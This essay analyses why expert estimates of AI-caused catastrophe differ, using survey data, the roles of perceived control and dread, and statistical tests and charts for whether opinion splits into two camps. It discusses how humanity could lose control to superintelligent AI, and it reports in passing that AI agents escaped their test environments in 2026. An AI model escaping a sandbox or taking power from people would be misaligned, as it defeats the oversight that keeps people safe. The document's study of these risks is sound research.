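# Perceived Control and the Split in Expert Estimates of AI Catastrophe

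## What do experts estimate, and what do control and dread have to do with it?

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree unusually widely about how likely it is to end in disaster for humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows the range with two posts on X. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, put the chance below 1% on 16 December 2023. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99% on 12 March 2024.

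Both men have also given more extreme figures. In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put LeCun's estimate under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's at 99.999999%. Yampolskiy's two figures are equivalent to odds of 99 to 1 and about a hundred million to 1. No evidence about AI is precise enough to distinguish between them, so both can fairly be read as "almost certain". Neither man has changed his view much since. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Yampolskiy argued in April 2026 that humanity had already lost the battle for control over superintelligence (machines far more capable than people at nearly everything), according to the notes to an interview transcript from The Singju Post (2026).

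Many prominent people give estimates between these two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Only surveys can show how common the views at either extreme are.

### What a probability means here

Figures like these go by the informal name p(doom): a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The probability is subjective. An insurer who says that one house in a thousand burns down each year has counted houses, but nobody can count civilizations that built superintelligence. For a one-off event the forecaster reports a degree of belief, and a comparison with a lottery gives the number its content. Someone at 10% regards the catastrophe as exactly as likely as drawing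 a red ball, blind, from an urn that holds ten red balls and ninety white ones. Offered a prize on either event, she would not care which one she got. (The prize has to stay imaginary when the event leaves no one to collect it.)

A single outcome can hardly prove such an estimate wrong. If AI goes well, that will be the result that people at 10% and at 1% both thought more likely. Forecasters usually earn trust through calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Nobody has such a record on human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and puts the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented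 technology. A guess can still be informative, because someone at 10% would accept much greater sacrifices to lower the risk than someone at 0.01%.

Breaking the guess into parts makes it easier to inspect. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 award, does this with four conditional probabilities:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

PA is the probability of a precondition. The middle factor is the probability that at least one of two further conditions, B and C, holds once A does, treating B and C as independent. PD is the probability that something averts the harm even then. With invented values of 80% for A, 30% each for B and C, and 50% for D, the result is about 20%. Raising D alone to 95% lowers the result to 2%. Two people who agree on A, B and C can therefore reach estimates a factor of ten apart because one of them has more confidence in the last safeguard. Since nobody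 knows the inputs, Bengio recommends averaging the product over a distribution of values, which a poll of experts could supply. The formula assumes that the world does not take the risks seriously far enough ahead of time.

### Which disaster, by when, and on what condition

"AI catastrophe" is a looser term than existential catastrophe. It covers any disaster that AI causes on the scale a given survey defines, from the death of a tenth of humanity up to extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts on AI put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, at 12%. Both figures appear in *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The same group of experts answered both questions, so the fourfold gap comes from the choice of event rather than from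 disagreement between experts.

Extinction cannot be more likely than the broader categories that include it. Mass death and disempowerment, the loss of humanity's power over its future, overlap only in part. If an AI-designed virus killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. If machines permanently took all power but kept everyone alive and comfortable, the catastrophe would be existential even though nobody died. In a statement that Axios quotes, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people want), and adds that most people "could die" if that happens. A single p(doom) figure would hide the difference in confidence between what Christiano expects and what he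 says could happen.

An estimate's time frame matters as much. In June 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys human civilization. Yampolskiy replied, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman settled on a hundred years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has put human extinction at over 10% within the next decade. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, so a listener who missed the word "decade" would badly misjudge how worried Hubinger is. Some widely cited estimates specify no time frame. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* does not convert AI researchers' 10% into a yearly risk, because the survey question sets no time limit.

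The remaining source of confusion is that some people's estimates assume superintelligence will be built, while others account for the chance that it won't be. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is built, can truthfully answer "50%" or "10%" (ignoring the risk from lesser systems).

### Two kinds of spread

Even when the event, date and condition are fixed, "experts are polarized about AI" can mean two things. One is spread between experts, where some give high estimates, others give low ones, and few fall in between. The other is spread within a forecast, where a single expert, asked to divide 100% among possible futures, puts most of it on the very good and very bad ones and little on those in the middle. Either kind of spread can be bimodal, meaning that the distribution has two separate peaks.

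Two invented experts, Ada and Ben, show that each kind can occur without the other.

| | AI catastrophe | Middling future | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, when they agree | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Ben, when they agree | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Ada, when they disagree | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Ben, when they disagree | 1% | 90% | 9% |

The two experts in the top half of the table don't divide into camps, since both foresee either disaster or something close to utopia. In the bottom half, the camps are sharply opposed, but neither expert is torn between extremes. Ada is fairly sure of catastrophe, and Ben is fairly sure that AI will turn out to be one more technology.

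Averages can hide the difference. If Ben swaps his last two figures, giving 9% to the middling future and 90% to the very good one, the two forecasts average 45.5% catastrophe, 9% middling and 45.5% very good. That is almost exactly what Ada and Ben each believed when they agreed. A chart of the average would look nearly the same whether the two people expected opposite extremes or each thought both extremes equally likely.

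A list of p(doom) values, by contrast, can reveal camps but not how each person divides the remaining probability. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% may assign the other 90% to utopia or to an ordinary century.

### Control and dread

Perceived controllability is how far a person believes that a hazard can be prevented, steered or stopped, whether or not it can be. The definition doesn't specify who has the control. For AI, it could be the person making the estimate, just as a driver, unlike a passenger, has some control over the risk of a crash. Few AI experts have much of this kind of control over the fate of humanity. Developers could also be the ones in control, and LeCun's confidence is largely in them. When AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, he told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes.

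The third candidate is humanity as a whole, acting through governments, treaties or a shared refusal to build. People can have confidence in humanity but none in developers. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, leaves 60% for outcomes other than doom, which according to the list consists largely of "we can pause". Yampolskiy holds that controlling superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion, but he still urges a turn to narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks). That advice makes sense only if people can still choose what to build. Respondents to a survey item such as "AI can be controlled" would therefore be answering several different questions.

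In risk research, dread is broader than fear. When people rate many hazards on many qualities, their ratings of how feared, catastrophic and fatal each hazard is tend to rise and fall together, often along with ratings of how uncontrollable it is. Researchers call this group of qualities dread, and people tend to see hazards that score high on it as very risky. Dread is distinct from probability, so an airline passenger can dread a crash while knowing that crashes are rare. Because the group often includes uncontrollability, a researcher who measures dread may already be measuring perceived control.

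Beliefs about control seem to line up with estimates of catastrophe. Field, who surveyed 111 AI experts, describes two clusters of belief, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts well-known figures by whether they think external control is sufficient, in four groups that run from "tractable" to "near-certain". This sorting is weak evidence because the estimates seem to have helped define the groups, which would then line up with them whatever the cause. The compilers grouped people by their reasoning and "not by the numbers alone", which suggests that the numbers played some part, and a label such as "near-certain" already describes a probability.

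### Three explanations and what each predicts

Expert estimates may split because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Suppose catastrophe is 90% likely if control fails and 2% likely if it holds. An expert who gives failure a 5% chance would then put the risk of catastrophe at about 6%, and one who gives it a 95% chance would put the risk at about 86%, even if they agreed on everything else.

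If this explanation is right, few individual forecasts should fall in the middle, and experts should agree much more when the question tells them whether people keep control of AI. The pattern should also hold when the question is reworded. But even if the risk of catastrophe depends on control, experts need not split into two camps. If their opinions about control were spread evenly from 5% to 95%, their estimates of catastrophe would be spread evenly too. To explain the camps, we also need a reason why opinions about control cluster at the two ends.

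The pattern may instead come from how the question is asked. People who have different events, dates and conditions in mind will give different numbers without disagreeing, and a survey can add distortions through its answer scale, its choice of whom to invite and the way its results are charted. If this explanation is right, the same experts should change their answers when the question changes, and the camps should shrink or disappear once everyone answers one precise question. The method of asking is unlikely to explain the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who disagree about whether anyone can control the technology at all, but it could much more easily explain a gap between two researchers who estimate 5% and 20%.

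Feelings about control and dread may instead push estimates apart. Dread could raise an estimate beyond what the evidence supports, and a feeling of control could lower it. LeCun told Forlini that followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffer from "paranoia" when they work in AI labs. A worried researcher could answer that engineers are prone to the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. Some staff at AI companies have sought counseling over fears that their work could cause serious harm. Their distress doesn't show whether dread has distorted their estimates, because a person who had soberly concluded that the risk is high would be distressed too.

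If the psychological explanation is right, experts with the same technical beliefs but different feelings will give different estimates, and a change in feeling will move an estimate even without new information. People with high estimates for AI will also tend to give high estimates for other dreaded hazards unrelated to computers.

A correlation between perceived control and expected catastrophe does not show that feelings bias experts' estimates, because it would also appear if experts simply disagreed about whether AI can be controlled. A driver who learns that her brakes have failed is right to think a crash more likely. To show bias, a study would have to change people's sense of control without changing the facts, or find that the feeling makes forecasts less accurate.

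The three explanations can all be partly true, and they can reinforce one another. Suppose the evidence alone would lead two experts to put the chance of losing control at 50%. If dread raises one expert's estimate to 70% and a sense of mastery lowers the other's to 30%, the fork described earlier puts their estimates of catastrophe at about 64% and 28%. The gap will probably widen further if the worried expert is asked about disempowerment with no date and the calm one about extinction by 2100. Without the fork, the same feelings would make little difference. If catastrophe were 30% likely when control fails and 20% likely when it holds, the two experts' estimates would be 27% and 23%.

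## Do expert estimates fall into two camps?

LeCun and Yampolskiy became well known partly because their views are so far apart. Finding out whether AI researchers in general cluster around two different answers requires asking a large number of them the same question, including the many who have never published an estimate. AI Impacts, a research group, ran such a survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the latest known to have been released. In October 2025, the survey's leader, Grace (2025), described the 2024 results in *FAQ* as "coming soon", but AI Impacts had still not posted them on its blog in January 2026.

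### What 2,778 AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 round of the survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could find an address for who had a recent paper at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. That was about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The journal version came out in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, and answers in this field can change quickly. Respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060, while respondents in 2023 gave the same chance by 2047.

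For the main question on outcomes, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts' term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Each respondent divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good (such as a rapid rise in human flourishing), fairly good, roughly neutral, fairly bad and extremely bad (such as human extinction). The question sets no deadline, and its assumption removes any doubt about whether people will build the technology.

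The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and the mean was 9%. Of all respondents, 58% put the chance at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Many respondents were both worried and hopeful, so expert estimates do not fall neatly into two camps. Among the 68% who were optimists on balance, nearly half (48%) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. These worried optimists made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of everyone who gave that outcome at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

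Each respondent had to divide 100% among the outcomes, so the answers also show how each person spread their forecast. Grace and colleagues found that 64% gave some probability to both extremes. A respondent who gave each extreme 1% would count towards that 64%, so the figure doesn't show that most researchers expect either disaster or utopia. The medians were 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad". Someone who gave both median answers would have 85% left for the three milder outcomes, compared with the 10% that Ada and Ben left when they agreed. Some respondents may well have made forecasts like theirs, but the typical answer was much less extreme.

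Researchers also did not move towards the extremes between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when AI risk became front-page news. The average probability they gave to extreme outcomes, good or bad, fell slightly. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in 2016 and has stayed there.

### How many people are in the middle

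Respondents also answered one of three versions of a more direct question about extinction, including one version about humanity's inability to control AI. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It had no deadline and did not tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The 1,321 people who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is about three times the median because a minority gave high answers.

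Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a better idea of how large that minority is. Kauk reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to compare them with those of language models, and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 70%, so at most one researcher in twenty gave a figure above 70%.

About 47% of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and 5% or fewer went above 70%, so at least 42% were between 10% and 70%. Almost no one would be in that range if the field consisted only of people like LeCun and people like Yampolskiy. The published figures fit a distribution in which about half of the researchers are at 5% or below and the rest are spread over a long range of higher values, with fewer people at higher estimates and very few near certainty.

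Answers to questions with ordered options also suggest that experts don't fall into two opposing camps, since most respondents avoided the extremes. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues summarize, 20% were extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, 52% were somewhat optimistic, 15% were somewhat pessimistic, and 2% were extremely pessimistic. AI Impacts also asked its own respondents which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose much slower progress and 16% chose much faster progress, while 80% chose the current speed or one moderately slower or faster.

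A yes-or-no question can't show whether expert estimates fall into two camps, because it divides people into two groups even if their underlying opinions differ only slightly. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, for example, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### Testing for two peaks

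Percentiles can rule out a large group of experts who are nearly certain of catastrophe, but detecting a smaller second peak at a lower estimate, such as 50%, requires the individual answers.

The simplest way to check for two camps is to draw a histogram. The analyst sorts the answers into bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, draws a bar for the number of people in each, and looks for two tall regions with a valley between them. The shape depends on the width of the bins. Wide bins can hide a valley, and narrow ones produce false peaks because people favor round numbers like 5%, 10% or 50% over numbers like 43%. The shape also depends on whether the analyst plots percentages or log-odds.

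The dip test, which the statisticians John Hartigan and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985, does without bins. It starts from the curve F(x), the share of respondents whose answer is x or lower. If the answers have a single peak, this curve gets steadily steeper up to the peak and then steadily flatter. If they have two, it rises, levels off in the valley and rises again. The test finds the single-peaked curve G that stays closest to F, and measures the largest vertical gap that remains between them:

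D = min over all single-peaked G of ( max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| )

D is near zero for a large sample with one peak and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half of the experts answer 1% and the other half answer 90%. To judge whether D is large, the analyst draws many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which counts as single-peaked but is a hard case for the test, and computes D for each. If the real D is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, a single peak is an implausible explanation of the data.

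A high D doesn't show how many peaks there are or where they lie. Rounding is a more serious problem here, because hundreds of identical answers at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% form spikes that can raise D even when experts don't fall into camps. A careful analyst would round the simulated samples the same way before comparing them with the real one.

A low D doesn't prove that there is only one camp, either. If two camps are equally large and have bell-shaped distributions of opinion with the same width, their combined histogram has two peaks only when the camps' centers are more than two standard deviations apart. (The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean.) Camps centered on 20% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 12 points, would form a single peak. The test can therefore detect only camps that are far apart, although "polarized" usually implies that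 they are.

The published analyses of the AI Impacts data mostly don't test whether the estimates form two camps. Grace and colleagues report medians, means and the shares of respondents above certain thresholds. Kauk used the Brown–Forsythe test, which compares how widely groups vary, and found that the researchers' answers varied about five times as much as the language models' answers. But answers can vary widely with one peak, two peaks or none. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online, so anyone can run a dip test for more than one peak.

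### Who chose to answer

Since 85% of the people invited didn't take part, the distribution of answers could partly reflect who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may lean towards alarm, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of this kind may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, because a researcher who expects AI to become extremely powerful may be more worried about it for that reason.

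Grace gives several reasons to think that alarmed researchers didn't distort the result much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid participants so that people without a strong interest would take part too. About 95% of people who answered any questions finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, a description that would fit almost any AI safety researcher. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

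The last point is strong evidence about the median, but whether estimates fall into two camps depends on the whole distribution, and the upper tail can grow without changing the median. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If those people were also more likely to respond, the survey overstates how common high estimates are. That would strengthen the case against a large camp of near-certain pessimists, because even with that bias, at most 5% of answers were above 70%.

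A bias at the low end would be harder to notice. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoided the survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who didn't respond, though Grace doubts the share is that high. If most of them think the risk is negligible, the true distribution has even more people near zero, which would make it more lopsided but wouldn't give it a second peak.

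### Setting different groups side by side

Much larger gaps appear between groups that different organizers recruited in different ways. The best-known example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in 2022. They brought together specialists in several kinds of catastrophe and superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

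The 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 quoted earlier is the AI experts' median in this tournament. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Both medians are uncertain because there were so few participants. Grace and colleagues quote slightly overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts.

The individual answers lay much further apart than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from experts and superforecasters ranged from just under one in a million to 37%. The top of that range is almost 400,000 times the bottom. But this spread doesn't amount to two camps. On an ordinary percentage scale, one in a million and 0.38% are practically the same point, so most participants would cluster near zero, with a thin tail to the right.

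The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that answers new questions every few months. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 and defines an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

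Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The 2100 estimate is five times higher under rapid progress, even though the same experts answered for both scenarios.

The highest estimates come from people who work on preventing catastrophe. In February 2026, ahead of an invitation-only summit, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and agreed to make their answers public. The question covered every cause, not only AI. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

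| Group | Event | Deadline and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 4.75% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | No deadline | 5% |
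| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | By 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |

A single histogram of the superforecasters' and safety leaders' estimates would probably have two humps, one below 1% and one between 20% and 30%. Part of the gap comes from the wording, because the safety leaders' question also counted disempowerment and causes other than AI. Much of the rest probably comes from recruitment. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it, and the few who do are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it. None of the 59 safety leaders answered below 5%, the median among AI researchers in general.

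The same filter may have affected the 2022 tournament. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk, whose field wasn't AI, gave AI extinction a median of 2%, close to the AI experts' 3% and about five times the superforecasters' figure. Technical knowledge of AI therefore can't fully explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. People who choose to study catastrophes may already consider them more likely, or years of studying one kind may make others easier to imagine. They may also know something about how disasters unfold that generalist forecasters miss.

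*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a survey at a Harvard event, shows how far an audience's interest in a topic can shift the average estimate. Before the event began, the audience put the probability of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. The two questions were similar, but the Harvard version added a condition that AI development proceeds "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from. There were also more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Still, people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are an extreme case of self-selection, and few of the differences in wording look large enough to triple the average.

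### A second peak among the worried

In the recent surveys, the answers come closest to forming two peaks among the 59 safety leaders, a group that outsiders would regard as one camp. Their most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster began at 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

Given the sample size, the second cluster contains fifteen people or slightly more, and at least two things could explain it without a split in opinion. Some respondents may have answered 50% because they felt unable to say which way things would go. Respondents also had different ideas of disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call a future disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people who expect the same future, with AI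 systems in charge and humans well looked after, could therefore end up in different clusters.

Some of the disagreement is probably real, though. Respondents who expected AI to automate nearly all jobs sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one). Squaring it shows that only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates is associated with differences in expected dates, so most of the gap between a safety leader at 20% and one at 80% must come from something else.

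### When the event changes, so do the sides

The 2026 panel's answers don't fit a split into fixed camps, in which the same people would be more worried whatever the question. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but were slightly more worried about this kind of event. The two panels had different members, so this isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. The answers do show that a low estimate for extinction can go together with a high estimate for lesser disasters, and the panelists' explanations suggest why. Some panelists expected a smaller event to serve as a warning and lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

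Definitions also account for what looks like the most alarming result. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts from many countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 was at least 10%, assuming that companies and governments continue as they are and add no new safeguards. The 2026 panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was only 1%, even with rapid progress.

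But "catastrophic" has a much broader meaning in the MIT study. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, which is about 800 times higher. The panel used the same $100 billion threshold in its question about major harm events, which its median expert thought more likely than not by 2050. The two groups may therefore disagree much less than a comparison of 10% with 1% suggests. The MIT figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise well above the typical expert's estimate.

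The MIT study can't show whether its experts form camps, because it used the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. People who see that they are outliers often move towards the others, so any camps that existed at the start could have shrunk by the final round.

### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

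A wide spread of estimates can exaggerate how much experts disagree if each expert is also very unsure. Researchers can check for this by comparing the uncertainty within each person's forecast with the disagreement between people.

The calculation behind such a comparison is easiest to follow for a quantity such as a date. Suppose that two experts forecast the year in which machines will outperform people at every task. One expects 2040 and the other 2060, and each forecast has a standard deviation of ten years. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because its parts add up:

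total variance = average variance within the forecasts + variance of the forecasts' means

Each forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, so the variance within each is 100. The two means, 2040 and 2060, are each ten years from 2050, so the variance between them is also 100, half of the total of 200. Although the experts disagree by twenty years, each considers the other's date quite possible, since it is only two standard deviations from their own.

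An equal division of this kind can occur with or without camps. If a hundred experts had the same ten-year uncertainty, and their central dates were spaced evenly from 2033 to 2067, the variance between them would again be about 100. An equal division implies that the experts are, on average, about as unsure of their own forecasts as they are divided from one another. People in two entrenched camps would disagree with each other much more than they doubted their own forecasts.

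## Can the way estimates are collected and plotted create two camps?

A chart of probability estimates can have two peaks even when the underlying opinions form a single bell curve. In an informal online poll about AI-caused extinction, many people chose the lowest or highest probability range, and fewer chose the ranges between. The pollster took this as a sign that people use fundamentally different methods to estimate the risk, since small disagreements would have produced a bell curve. One reader replied that a single, very wide bell curve in log-odds would also produce two peaks when plotted as percentages.

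### How one bell curve gets two peaks

If p is a person's probability, their log-odds are

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. Probabilities above 50% mirror these, so 99% has 4.6.

The log-odds scale suits opinions because evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor, which adds a fixed amount to their log-odds. If experts differ through many small, independent judgments about the evidence, these amounts sum, and the experts' log-odds tend to form a bell curve.

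The curve can easily be very wide. Multiplying several uncertain numbers gives results that range over many orders of magnitude, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. If experts break a catastrophe into five steps and give each step anything from 10% to 90%, their final estimates can range from 0.001% to 59%. Multiplication can also mislead when the steps aren't independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, probably because a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Two experts could agree on every step and still reach very different totals if only one of them treats the steps as independent.

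The bell curve changes shape when someone converts it to percentages. A step of one unit up from 50% leads to 73%, while the same step up from 1% leads only to 2.7%. People who are spread out in log-odds near the ends of the scale therefore crowd into a narrow band of percentages, which makes the chart taller there. If f(x) is the height of the bell curve at log-odds x, the height of the converted curve is

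g(p) = f(x) / (p(1 − p))

The conversion multiplies the curve's height by 4 at 50% and by about 101 at 1%. If this multiplier rises faster than the bell curve falls away from its center, the chart gets new peaks.

The peaks and troughs of g are where the slope of its logarithm is zero. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

ln g = constant − (x − μ)² / (2σ²) − ln p − ln(1 − p)

As x rises, ln p rises at the rate 1 − p and ln(1 − p) falls at the rate p. The slope is therefore zero when (x − μ) / σ² = 2p − 1. Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(x/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, every peak or trough satisfies

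x − μ = σ² tanh(x/2)

Suppose opinion centers on 50%, so μ = 0. Then x = 0 is always a solution. The left side of the equation is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is a curve whose slope at zero is σ²/2. When σ² is 2 or less, the curve never rises above the line for positive x, and the chart has a single peak at 50%. When σ² is greater than 2, the curve starts above the line, then flattens and crosses it again, and the same happens in mirror image for negative x. The chart then has two peaks, with a trough at 50%.

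A variance of 2 isn't extreme, since about two thirds of the group are between 20% and 80%. At a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), the peaks on the probability scale are already at about 2% and 98%, although more people are at 50% than at any other point on the log-odds scale.

### What the informal poll can and can't tell us

The reader who defended the single curve estimated a mean of −2.5 (about 8%) and a standard deviation of 5. The curve divides people as follows (shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

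| Probability of extinction | Width in log-odds | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Unlimited | 34% |
| 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 30% |
| 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Above 99% | Unlimited | 8% |

There is only one camp in this example, but a histogram with ten bars of equal width would appear to show two. The lowest bar would hold 52% of people, the highest would hold 17%, and none of the other eight would hold more than 7%. Those eight bars cover the range from 10% to 90%, which looks large but is narrower than one standard deviation in log-odds, while the range below 1% has no lower limit.

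Still, the poll doesn't prove that opinion had one center. It offered only four ranges, and because the shares must add up to 100%, only three are independent. A bell curve has two adjustable numbers, so three independent shares are a weak test of whether it fits, and two real camps could have produced the same four shares.

The AI Impacts survey doesn't have a second peak. The farther the median is from 50%, the more spread a second peak requires. With a median of 5%, the standard deviation has to be above about 2.5 in log-odds. A bell curve in log-odds with the same median (5%) and 95th percentile (70%) as the answers to the survey's general extinction question has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Plotted as percentages, it has one peak near zero and a long tail, much like the distribution the published figures suggest. The match is rough, because the curve puts 37% of researchers at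 10% or more and the actual share was 47%.

Plotting estimates as percentages can also hide camps. If half of a group clustered around 0.01% and the other half around 1%, a percentage chart would show one spike near zero. On a log-odds scale, the two centers would be 4.6 units apart, and if each camp had a standard deviation of 1, the chart would clearly show two peaks. Log-odds are therefore better for finding real camps.

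Log-odds charts have a weakness at very low probabilities, however. They place one in a million as far from one in a billion as 0.1% is from 50%, and they can't show an answer of exactly zero. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament. The lowest answer above zero was equivalent to about one in 100 billion by 2100. If some people write "0" and others write a tiny probability, a chart could show a wide disagreement between people who all mean "practically impossible".

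### Changing the format of the question

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that answers about rare events can depend enormously on the answer format. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 2% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The 2% estimate was between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians.

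In a follow-up, the organizers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give their estimates as "1-in-X". The median for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million.

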